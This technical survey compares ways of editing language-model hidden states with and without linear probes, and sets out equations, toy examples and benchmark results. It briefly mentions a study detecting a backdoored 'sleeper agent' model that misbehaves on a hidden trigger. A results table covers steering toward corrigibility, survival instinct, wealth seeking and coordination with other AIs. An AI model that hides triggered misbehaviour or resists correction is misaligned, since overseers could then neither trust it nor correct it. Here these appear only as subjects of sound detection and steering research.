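# Editing a language model's internal representations with and without linear probes: how the two compare

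## What a probe does in an intervention, and what it means to do without one

A language model turns a text into long lists of numbers, transforms them step by step and then assigns a probability to every possible next word. Researchers can change those numbers while the model is running, either to find out what the model relies on or to make it write differently, for instance more truthfully. They have to decide where to make the change, in which direction and how strongly. They can base some or all of these decisions on a linear probe, a simple classifier trained beforehand to recognise an attribute, such as a plural subject or a true statement, in the model's internal numbers. They can also work without a trained classifier, using averages over examples, the model's own output, or an edit optimised directly for its effect.

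### Hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is the hidden state. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 it has 4,096 coordinates. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the work of a layer as a sum:

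$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a$ comes from the layer's attention heads, parallel units that bring in information from other tokens, and $f$ comes from a small network that processes each token separately. Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so the literature treats the running total as a single channel through the model, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score (a logit) for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

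An intervention changes $h$, or the output of a single head, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. The model's weights need not change.

### The linear probe

A linear probe for a yes-or-no attribute computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $w$ holds one weight per coordinate of the hidden state, $b$ is a constant, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Take a toy hidden state with two coordinates, $h = (1, 0.5)$, and a probe with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$. The sum is 1 and the probability 0.73. Adding half of $w$ to $h$ lifts the sum to 3.5 and the probability to 0.97. This is why a probe can supply the direction of an edit as well as a reading: moving the hidden state along $w$ raises the probe's score faster than moving it the same distance any other way.

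To train the probe, researchers run the model on labelled examples, store the hidden states and adjust $w$ and $b$, leaving the model itself unchanged. They usually minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), for example, trains such a probe to predict whether a model will call an external tool, using the hidden state from before the model produces any reasoning, and counts a probability of 0.5 or more as a yes.

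The simplest way to score a probe is by its accuracy on examples left out of training. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) trained one probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B to separate true from false answers, using four fifths of the data for training and the rest for checking. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, and the best was 83.3% accurate.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues probed the language model BERT and got 93.5% accuracy for named entities (whether a token is part of the name of a person, a place, and so on) and 85.1% for the beginnings of phrases. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 86.1% on named entities and 59.3% on phrase beginnings, so probing improved on the baseline by 7.4 percentage points for named entities and 25.8 for phrase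 beginnings.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids part of this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the attribute scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two plural subjects score 0.9 and 0.4 and two singular subjects score 0.6 and 0.1, the plural subject scores higher in three of the four plural-singular pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC needs no cut-off between yes and no, so it also works for scores that are not probabilities.

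### Why a readable attribute may be an unused one

An accurate probe shows that the hidden state contains enough information to recover the attribute, but it doesn't show whether later layers use that information.

A probe can detect a property that the model doesn't need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every subject was singular, so that subject number could not help. A probe still told singular from plural subjects in other sentences with 76–80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Its accuracy was only slightly higher, at 77–82%, on encoders trained on an ordinary mix of sentences. Much of the information was already in the pretrained word vectors, and training the encoders did not remove it. The encoder designs predate transformers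 and the probe was a small nonlinear network, so the percentages do not carry over to today's models, but unneeded information plausibly persists in them in the same way.

Many probes can also reach the same accuracy while picking out different directions, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains. We therefore can't tell from accuracy which of those directions the model uses, if it uses any.

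An intervention can test whether a model uses an attribute, because changing an attribute it uses in the hidden state should change the output. Elazar and colleagues erased attributes from BERT's hidden states and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Removing coarse part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so most of the loss came from removing the part-of-speech information in particular. Removing information about where phrases begin, which a probe had read quite well, barely changed accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. When the words were masked and BERT had to guess them from context, the same removal lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%.

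For some attributes, editing with a probe can change a model's behavior. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject number to adjust a language model's hidden states, after which the model did better on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. But a near-perfect probe does not guarantee that an edit will have an effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports probe scores of at least 0.999 at every layer of two models that handle both images and text. Editing along one direction had an effect of 33.2 percentage points in one of them, Chameleon-7B, and no effect distinguishable from zero in the other, BAGEL.

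A null result can be misleading, though. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a model may hold the same information in several places, so editing one of them may not change its behaviour.

### Explaining a model and changing its behaviour

These experiments are all meant to explain how a model works. Many other interventions have a practical aim, such as fewer false answers, and the two aims call for different standards. Erasing part-of-speech information made BERT much worse at predicting words, which was informative, but nobody would deploy the resulting model. Somebody who wants truthful answers can accept an edit without knowing why it works, as long as the model stays useful. Li and colleagues say they do not claim to understand what their edit does inside the model.

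For explanation, what counts is that the edit changed the intended attribute and only that. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, discuss this as a tension between completeness, how fully an edit changes the encoding of the target attribute, and selectivity, how far it leaves other attributes alone. More powerful edits tend to be more complete and to do more collateral damage. (Some probing papers use "selectivity" for something else: the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and its accuracy on randomly assigned ones.)

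### Three kinds of edit

Suppose a model has processed "The cat" and is about to continue with "runs". Its hidden state encodes, among other things, that the subject is singular.

Steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ points from singular towards plural and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Because the vector is fixed, a state that is already plural moves further in that direction. A value swap makes the state encode "plural" instead of "singular", so the model continues with "run" as if the text had been "The cats". Erasure removes the number information, ideally leaving the model no basis in the subject for choosing between "runs" and "run".

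To measure how much such an edit alters the output, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $P$ for the probabilities after the edit and $Q$ for those before it,

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

In a vocabulary of two tokens, "runs" might have probability 0.9 and "run" 0.1 before an edit. If $P$ is the distribution after the edit and $Q$ the one before, an erasure that leaves both tokens at 0.5 gives a KL divergence of $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$. Swapping the two probabilities gives about 1.76, a small shift to 0.88 and 0.12 gives 0.002, and identical distributions give 0. Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ in the formula would change the erasure's value to 0.37.

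KL divergence measures the size of a change but doesn't measure whether the change was wanted. A large value on the sentence about the cat may be what the edit was meant to produce. On unrelated text, it indicates a side effect. Li and colleagues check for such side effects by comparing the model's predictions on ordinary web text with and without their edit.

### The jobs a probe can do

In an edit of any of these kinds, a probe can do up to three jobs.

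A probe can be used to choose where to edit. Researchers train one on every layer or head and edit where accuracy is highest, assuming that the place where an attribute is easiest to read is also a good place to change it. A probe can also supply the direction of the edit, through its weights $w$ or through the boundary where its prediction changes from one value to the other. Finally, it can determine when to edit, or how strongly. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (Jiang, So and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design in which the edit is applied only when a probe detects signs of an undesirable answer. The probe's score also gives the distance from a hidden state $h$ to the boundary, $|w \cdot h + b| / \lVert w \rVert$, and so how large a push would move it across.

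A method can use a probe for only some of these jobs. Inference-Time Intervention is the best-known example. It ranks attention heads by probe accuracy and edits only the top ones, but within each head it pushes along the mean difference, the average over true answers minus the average over false ones. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) discusses it alongside Contrastive Activation Addition, which also steers along a difference of averages but uses no probe. Comparing these two methods would therefore reveal little about probe directions, since neither uses one. A method that does one job without a probe may also not do another job at all. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) proposes Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI) as a probe-free value swap. HDMI computes its direction from the model's own output but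 assumes the site has already been chosen.

### What "probe-free" covers

A probe-free intervention uses no trained classifier to set its site, direction, strength or trigger. Most such interventions still use labels. FLORAIN, the method of Jiang and colleagues, learns its edit from answers marked as desirable or undesirable. HDMI requires a token to promote and a token to demote for each sentence, such as "are" and "is". Computing a mean difference requires two labelled groups. So even when a probe-free method has an advantage over a probe-based one, it may not require less labelling.

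A mean difference can also work as a detector, which is the other source of confusion. Projecting a hidden state onto it gives a score that tends to be higher when the attribute is present. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues did this with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger. They took the difference between the average hidden states for a "yes" and a "no" to a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and used it to identify triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. Barez and colleagues classify this as a linear probe. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) also scores answers with a mean difference, computed from fifty examples, but stresses that its method differs from probing because it "trains nothing".

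It is useful to distinguish methods with a probe from those without one by whether they train a classifier, because training can make the probe's direction $w$ differ from the difference between the class means. Training moves $w$ towards whatever better separates the labelled examples, including accidents of the sample. The mean difference isn't optimised in this way, but bad data can still affect it. If the true answers in the set happen to be longer, length will be part of the direction.

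The discriminant direction is a borderline case. It adjusts the difference between class means for how examples vary within each class, as linear discriminant analysis does, and statisticians count that method as a classifier. But computing it takes only averages and covariances, with no fitting to prediction errors, so it is probe-free under the definition used here. *Steering Awareness* (2025) also lists it separately from its probe-based steering vectors.

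The table classifies the main methods by these criteria. It describes each method in its usual form, and a variant may fit the description in a different row.

| Method | Edit | Job of a trained probe | Where the direction or new state comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Activation Addition | Steering | None | Mean difference |
| Probe-weight steering | Steering | Gives the direction | Probe weights |
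| Inference-Time Intervention | Steering | Chooses the heads | Mean difference |
| Probe-triggered steering | Steering | Decides when to act | Varies |
| FLORAIN | Steering, with a push that depends on the input | None | An edit trained on desirable and undesirable answers |
| AlterRep | Value swap | Gives the directions and the boundary to cross | Probe weights |
| Gradient edits against a probe | Value swap | Gives the direction and the verdict to reach | Gradient of the probe |
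| HDMI | Value swap | None | Gradient of the model's own output |
| Activation patching | Value swap | None | Hidden state from a run on another text |
| Amnesic probing | Erasure | Gives the directions and decides when to stop | Weights of a series of probes |
| Closed-form erasure | Erasure | None | Class averages and covariances |

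## Adding a direction: probe weights, mean differences and trained steering vectors

Steering, the simplest of these edits, adds $\alpha v$ to a hidden state, usually at every token the model generates. The strength $\alpha$ is the distance the hidden state moves if the vector $v$ has length 1; if $v$ keeps its original length, $\alpha$ is a multiplier, so 0.5 adds half of $v$. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025) expresses several published methods in this form, including Contrastive Activation Addition and two variants of Inference-Time Intervention. These methods differ in where they act and how they compute the added vector.

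### Where the vector comes from

Suppose we want a model to write more warmly about films. We collect positive and negative reviews, run the model on each and store the hidden states at one layer. There are four common ways to turn them into a vector.

One is to train a logistic-regression probe and steer along its weights. With $y_i = 1$ for a positive review, $y_i = 0$ for a negative one and $p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$, training on cross-entropy solves

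$$\min_{w,b} \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big]$$

and $v$ is $w$ scaled to length 1. The data need labels but need not come in pairs. The language model runs once on each example, and fitting the probe afterwards is cheap. This objective rewards $w$ only for telling the two kinds of review apart. How the model would write if its hidden states moved along $w$ plays no part in it.

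The mean difference needs no fitting at all:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i} h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i} h_i^{-}$$

Contrastive Activation Addition computes a steering vector by averaging the difference in activations between paired prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the desired answer and the other with the letter of the other answer. Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's cancels much of what is unrelated to the behaviour, such as the topic of the question.

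The mean difference does have an objective, although nobody has to run an optimiser to meet it. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, asked which single vector, added to every negative hidden state, brings it closest to its positive partner:

$$\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h^{+} - h^{-} - v \rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $v = \mathbb{E}[h^{+} - h^{-}]$, the mean difference. For example, if three pairs in one dimension differ by 1, 2 and 6, adding the mean of 3 leaves an average squared error of 4.67, while adding 2 leaves 5.67. The proof holds for any data with finite means, but a small distance between hidden states doesn't guarantee the right output.

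A third option is the top principal component of the differences $d_i = h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}$, the direction in which they vary most:

$$\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \; \sum_i \big( v \cdot (d_i - \bar d\,) \big)^2$$

Finding the principal component of the differences takes about as much computation as finding their mean, plus one matrix decomposition. However, the component can miss the direction we want. Suppose three differences are $(2, 1)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(2, -1)$. Their mean is $(2, 0)$, so positive and negative examples clearly differ along the first coordinate. But the differences vary only in the second coordinate, so the principal component is $(0, 1)$, at a right angle to the mean. Im and Li found something close to this in real data on corrigibility, a model's willingness to let humans correct it. The component's sign is also arbitrary, so someone has to check which way is "more positive".

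Researchers can also train $v$ on the model's own language-modelling loss, the same loss that trains the model to predict text. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, call the result a supervised steering vector. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ that shows the wanted behaviour, training solves

$$\max_v \; \sum_{t} \log P\big(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x;\; h \leftarrow h + v\big)$$

A steering vector is trained to make the desired text more probable, so its effect on the output is part of the objective. Training requires responses that show the behaviour but, in principle, no negative examples. It takes more computation than fitting a probe or calculating a mean difference, because every training step runs the model and sends gradients back through all the layers above the edit.

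Wu and colleagues also introduced a variant, Rank-1 Representation Finetuning (ReFT-r1), that trains one vector to detect a concept and to steer towards it. Each token gets the score $\text{ReLU}(h_i \cdot v)$, which is the projection onto $v$ with negative values set to zero. During training, the model adds $v$ to every token, multiplied by the average of the $k$ highest scores in the text. The loss is the usual language-modelling loss plus a penalty on all the other scores:

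$$\min_v \; -\sum_t \log P\big(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x;\; h \leftarrow h + s v\big) + \lambda \sum_{i \notin \text{top-}k} |a_i|$$

where $a_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $s$ the average of the top $k$. In training, then, the size of the push depends on how strongly the text already expresses the concept. For steering, ReFT-r1 adds a fixed multiple of $v$, like the other methods. Its inventors describe it as a combination of probing and supervised steering, but the loss has no term for predicting labels, so it does not train a probe in the sense used here.

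### Early comparisons on truthfulness

Li and colleagues use the mean difference in Inference-Time Intervention, but they also tested other directions in LLaMA-7B's attention heads. They scored each on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The score was about 31% for both the unedited model and random directions, about 35% for probe weights and about 42% for the mean difference. The mean difference also changed the model's output on ordinary web text more, with a KL divergence from the unedited model of about 0.27, compared with about 0.06 for the probe weights. Li and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each direction, so a larger edit along the probe weights would probably not have closed the gap in scores.

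Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested more directly whether a model uses such a direction. They asked Llama 2 models to label short factual statements as true or false. They added a truth direction to the model's hidden states while it read false statements, and subtracted it while it read true ones. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect on the label and 1 means the model treated false statements just like true ones, or the reverse. In seven of eight conditions, the mean difference had a larger effect than either probe weights or a direction found without labels. All three directions classified the statements about equally well.

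### AxBench

Truthfulness is a single attribute, and the mean difference might happen to suit it. Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare methods on many open-ended concepts. They used 500 concepts at each of layers 10 and 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. The concepts range from rental services and biographical information to C++ syntax.

Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them positive. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples by answering instructions and working the concept into each answer. The negative examples are Gemma's ordinary answers to other instructions.

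The benchmark has two parts. For detection, each method scores new passages, including difficult ones that use a related word in a different sense, and its result is the AUROC averaged over concepts. For steering, the edited model answers ten everyday instructions per concept at 14 different strengths. Five of the instructions serve to choose the best strength, and the other five give the result. GPT-4o mini acts as judge and gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it includes the concept ($C$), how relevant it is to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is their harmonic mean,

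$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

or 0 if any of the three is 0.

The harmonic mean heavily penalises a low score on any one measure, as one of the paper's examples shows. Gemma-2-9B had to explain natural selection while expressing "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". When prompted to express this concept, it compared nature to an artist working on a sculpture and scored 1 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 2 for fluency, giving an overall score of 1.5. When steered with ReFT-r1, it described a meadow full of birds in sunset colours and scored 1, 1 and 2, giving 1.2 overall. With weaker steering, its answer stayed on topic but left the concept out, so the overall score was 0.

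The prompting baseline is fairly strong. GPT-4o mini writes a tailored prompt for each concept, sometimes with examples, and this prompt goes before the instruction. For detection, GPT-4o mini rates the concept's presence in a passage.

| Method | Detection, mean AUROC | Steering, 2B layer 10 | 2B layer 20 | 9B layer 20 | 9B layer 31 | Steering, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
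| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.912 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 |

The probe and the mean difference performed almost identically as detectors, scoring 0.940 and 0.942, with no statistically significant difference between them or from ReFT-r1. The mean difference steered better at all four sites, and its average steering score was almost two and a half times the probe's, though both were low on a scale that runs to 2. The top principal component of differences between randomly paired examples did poorly at both tasks, scoring 0.712 for detection and 0.127 for steering, but it still steered slightly better than the probe.

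Another AxBench comparison also shows that better detection does not always bring better steering. Wu and colleagues steered with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to break a hidden state down into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. When they selected features by how well each one detected the concept in the training data, rather than by the features' existing descriptions, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

 

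The exact scores depend on details of the set-up. To save computation, Wu and colleagues chose each vector's training settings, such as the learning rate, based on how well the vector detected ten concepts. The settings that give the best detection may not give the best steering, either for the probe or for the trained vector, which is meant for steering.

The edit moves the hidden state along $v$ by a steering factor times the largest projection onto $v$ in the detection data, so the edit is smaller along directions in which hidden states vary little.

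The training data are also flawed because GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so any method can partly separate them by style. A classifier that only counts words reached a detection score of 0.914.

### A repeat with matched pairs

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, removed that flaw. For each of their 500 concepts, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered the same 72 instructions twice, once with the concept and once without it. They tested 23 methods at layer 20 of the same two Gemma models, using the same three judge scores. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B on English instructions, averaged over 50 concepts. Each number is the change from the unsteered model's score on the 0–2 scale.

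| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.706 | 0.541 | 0.348 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.319 | 0.206 |
| Mean difference | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

Yang and colleagues list only methods that raised the overall score by at least 0.1, which include the mean difference but not the linear probe. The mean difference therefore still outperformed the probe with cleaner data. But it was less efficient than ReFT-r1, which raised the concept score by more than twice as much, with a slightly larger loss in relevance and a smaller loss in fluency.

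The trained vector's results differed most between the two studies. In AxBench its overall score at this layer was 0.001, while in this study it improved the overall score by at least 0.1. Both teams used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data, so the matched pairs plausibly explain the difference. The near-zero AxBench score is therefore poor evidence against training a vector on the language-modelling loss. ReFT-r1 did well in both studies.

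Training a vector takes more data than computing a mean difference, however. When Yang and colleagues cut the training set from 144 examples to as few as six, the mean difference kept a relatively large part of its effect, while ReFT-r1 needed more examples to approach its full effect. The mean difference may be the better choice when only a handful of examples are available, even though its full effect is smaller.

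Yang and colleagues found that no steering method beat prompting outright. Some made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting did, but always with more side effects, averaged over eleven measures including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety. Steering does have an adjustable strength, which a prompt lacks.

### Where the mean difference wins, and where it loses

AxBench tests whether a model brings up a topic, while Im and Li tested behaviours such as refusing requests, seeking wealth, coordinating with other AI systems and "one-boxing", a choice in a philosophical puzzle about a game against a reliable predictor. They compared the mean difference, the top principal component of differences and a probe's weights, all at layer 13 of a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters.

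In the multiple-choice test, each vector had its own multiplier between 0.5 and 3, chosen on separate validation questions. In the open-ended test, GPT-4 rated written answers for the target behaviour, and the score is the difference between the ratings with the vector added and with it subtracted.

| Behaviour | Multiple choice, % correct: mean difference | Principal component | Probe | Open-ended, rating difference: mean difference | Principal component | Probe |
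|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 74 | 48 | 52 | 0.22 | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| Corrigibility | 90 | 68 | 82 | 2.28 | −0.16 | 7.58 |
| One-boxing | 64 | 48 | 50 | 2.66 | −0.46 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 90 | 64 | 80 | 0.40 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Self-awareness | 80 | 32 | 36 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Survival instinct | 64 | 58 | 44 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 1.46 |
| Wealth seeking | 62 | 56 | 54 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 2.52 |

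On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference beat the probe every time, by 8 to 44 percentage points. Im and Li take this as support for their proof, but some of the lead may come from the vectors' lengths. Im and Li scaled the probe's vector to the standard deviation of the hidden states along it, which made it much shorter than the mean difference, and they limited the multiplier to at most 3. In their plots for corrigibility, the two vectors point in similar directions and differ mostly in length.

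In written answers, the probe had a larger effect than the mean difference on three of the seven behaviours. For corrigibility its effect was more than three times as large, which a difference in vector length can't explain. Averaged over all seven behaviours, the rating difference was 1.65 for the probe and 1.09 for the mean difference, although corrigibility accounts for most of the probe's total. So the mean difference is a good default for behaviours like these, but it can't be relied on for every one.

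The mean difference also had a drawback on the multiple-choice test. Im and Li found that, on questions where the unsteered model already preferred the target answer, steering with the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The probe's vector raised it for all seven, by 1 to 12 points. The mean difference still did better overall because it gained so much on the questions the model had been getting wrong.

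This fits with how the vector is built. It is the average step from a negative hidden state to a positive one, so it is unnecessary for a state that is already positive. A shorter vector does less damage to such states, which may partly explain why the probe did well on these questions.

Rodríguez and colleagues point out a related limit, which is that adding any fixed vector changes the mean of the hidden states but not their spread. Suppose that, in one coordinate, toxic texts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and non-toxic texts have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Adding the mean difference of 3 moves a toxic text from 2 to 5, which is four standard deviations above the non-toxic mean and a value the later layers rarely receive. If we halve the text's distance from the toxic mean before adding 3, it ends up at 4, only two standard deviations above the non-toxic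 mean.

Linear-AcT fits a scale and a shift for each coordinate. In Gemma-2-2B, activations for toxic and non-toxic sentences have different spreads. Linear-AcT cut the frequency of toxic output by a factor of up to 7.5 in that model and 4.3 in Llama-3-8B, with little effect on general performance. It goes beyond plain addition without training a probe.

### Improving the probe

The probes in these comparisons may not have been very good. A hidden state has thousands of coordinates, and researchers often have only hundreds of labelled examples. With more coordinates than examples, some boundary usually separates the two classes perfectly. Logistic regression then has no finite solution, because doubling the weights always lowers the loss. The resulting direction can depend heavily on which examples were in the sample.

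Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, address this with a ridge penalty, which makes large weights costly:

$$\min_{w,b} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\!\big(1 + e^{-\tilde y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $\tilde y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $x_i$ is the hidden state with each coordinate rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For every model, layer and concept, they choose the $\lambda$ that gives the highest validation accuracy. They then convert the weights back to the original scale and normalise them to get $v$.

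The penalty made the probe classify more accurately. Across six models and six datasets, on topics including sentiment, sarcasm, hate speech and factual claims, RAPTOR averaged 86.6% accuracy at the best layer. The same kind of probe with a preset penalty averaged 83.6%, and classifying by the mean difference averaged 82.7%.

Tuning the penalty also made the direction more stable. Gao and colleagues retrained 20 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the data, and compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, where 1 means that they lie along the same line. The median similarity across settings was 0.90 with the tuned penalty and 0.81 with the preset one. The mean difference was even more stable, as expected of an average, and much faster to compute.

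A simplified mathematical model in the paper connects the penalty with stability. Split the learned direction into a part of size $a$ along the true direction and a part of size $s$ at a right angle to it, which is noise. Two probes trained on separate samples then have a cosine similarity of about

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2 + s^2}$$

The similarity is 0.5 if the two parts are equal and 0.8 if $a$ is twice $s$. The penalty $\lambda$ changes the balance between the two parts, and setting it too high or too low can hurt.

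For steering, Gao and colleagues let the probe set the strength too. The probe's raw score is $g = w \cdot h + b$, and adding $\alpha v$ raises it by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$. To reach a target score $g_0$, they therefore need

$$\alpha = \max\left(0,\; \frac{g_0 - g}{\lVert w \rVert}\right)$$

A target probability of 0.9999 corresponds to $g_0 \approx 9.2$. If a hidden state has $g = -1$ and the weights have length 2, $\alpha$ is about 5.1. States that already meet the target stay as they are.

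With this rule, every hidden state in their main steering test reached its target, for sentiment, sarcasm, hate speech and factual claims alike. This result was almost certain because the same probe sets the push and measures the result. The size of the push is more informative. The median was between about 4 and 12, depending on the dataset and direction, but some layers needed pushes of up to 249.

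In the more informative test, the model continued 100 neutral prompts about films, with three random seeds each, and a language model judged the continuations without being told which method had produced them. When all outputs were valid, RAPTOR's vectors produced stronger sentiment than those of Gaussian Concept Subspace, which describes a concept by a distribution of directions, and the text was about as natural.

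That test did not include the mean difference, so we don't know whether a better probe would steer better than the mean difference. AxBench makes this somewhat doubtful, because Wu and colleagues kept their probe's weights at length 1 during training, which stopped them from growing without limit, and the probe still steered poorly. A tuned penalty might still have found a better direction, but nobody can tell from the probe's accuracy alone.

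## Why the direction that reads an attribute best may not change it best

On AxBench, probe weights and mean differences detected concepts equally well, but mean differences steered the model better. One reason may be that a probe can use any coordinate that helps separate the classes, even one that carries no information about the attribute.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses brain recordings to explain how an uninformative coordinate can help a classifier. Suppose one electrode records the signal we want to detect plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first leaves the signal, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). The second electrode gets as much weight as the first, although it records none of the signal.

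The same could happen in a language model. If one coordinate mixed sentiment with text length and another held only length, a sentiment probe would put a large negative weight on the second. Steering along the probe's weights would then change the length coordinate too.

### Deriving the discriminant direction

Let $\Delta\mu$ be the mean difference and $\Sigma$ the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much each coordinate varies among examples of the same class and how the coordinates vary together. If we project the hidden states onto a direction $w$, the class means end up $w \cdot \Delta\mu$ apart, and the variance within each class is $w^\top \Sigma w$. To separate the classes well, we want the gap to be large compared with the spread, so we maximise

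$$J(w) = \frac{(w \cdot \Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\Sigma w = \frac{w^\top \Sigma w}{w \cdot \Delta\mu}\, \Delta\mu$$

The fraction is a single number, so it affects only the length of $w$. The best direction is therefore

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

This is the discriminant direction. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC than the projection onto this direction. Under those conditions, logistic regression finds the same direction given enough data, so the discriminant is a reasonable stand-in for a good probe.

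Take a hidden state with two coordinates. The classes differ by 1 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second, so $\Delta\mu = (1, 0)$. Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8. Then

$$\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

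The second coordinate gets a large negative weight only because it helps cancel noise in the first. When the second coordinate is high, the first is probably high for reasons unrelated to the attribute, and the negative weight corrects for that.

If the class means of a score lie $d'$ standard deviations apart, the difference between the scores of a random positive and a random negative example has mean $d'$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUROC is 0.76 for the mean difference, where $d' = 1$, and 0.88 for the discriminant, where $d' = 1/\sqrt{0.36} \approx 1.67$.

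The correction is a drawback for steering. A push of length 1 along the discriminant moves the hidden state by 0.78 along $\Delta\mu$ and by −0.62 along the second coordinate. If later layers respond only to the first coordinate, the push has about a fifth less effect than one of the same length along $\Delta\mu$. If they use the second coordinate for something else, the push changes that too.

The loss can be much larger. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the classes again differ only in the first coordinate, but the discriminant is proportional to (1, 2), so the uninformative second coordinate has twice the weight of the first. A push of length 1 along that direction would move the representation only 0.45 along the mean difference.

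### From the probe's weights back to the mean difference

Haufe and colleagues call the probe's weights a filter, because they extract a signal, and distinguish them from the pattern, which describes how the signal shows up in the data. They proved that multiplying the filter by the covariance of the data recovers the pattern. For a single probe,

$$a \propto \Sigma_h w$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all the hidden states, with both classes pooled. Each entry of $a$ is proportional to the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score.

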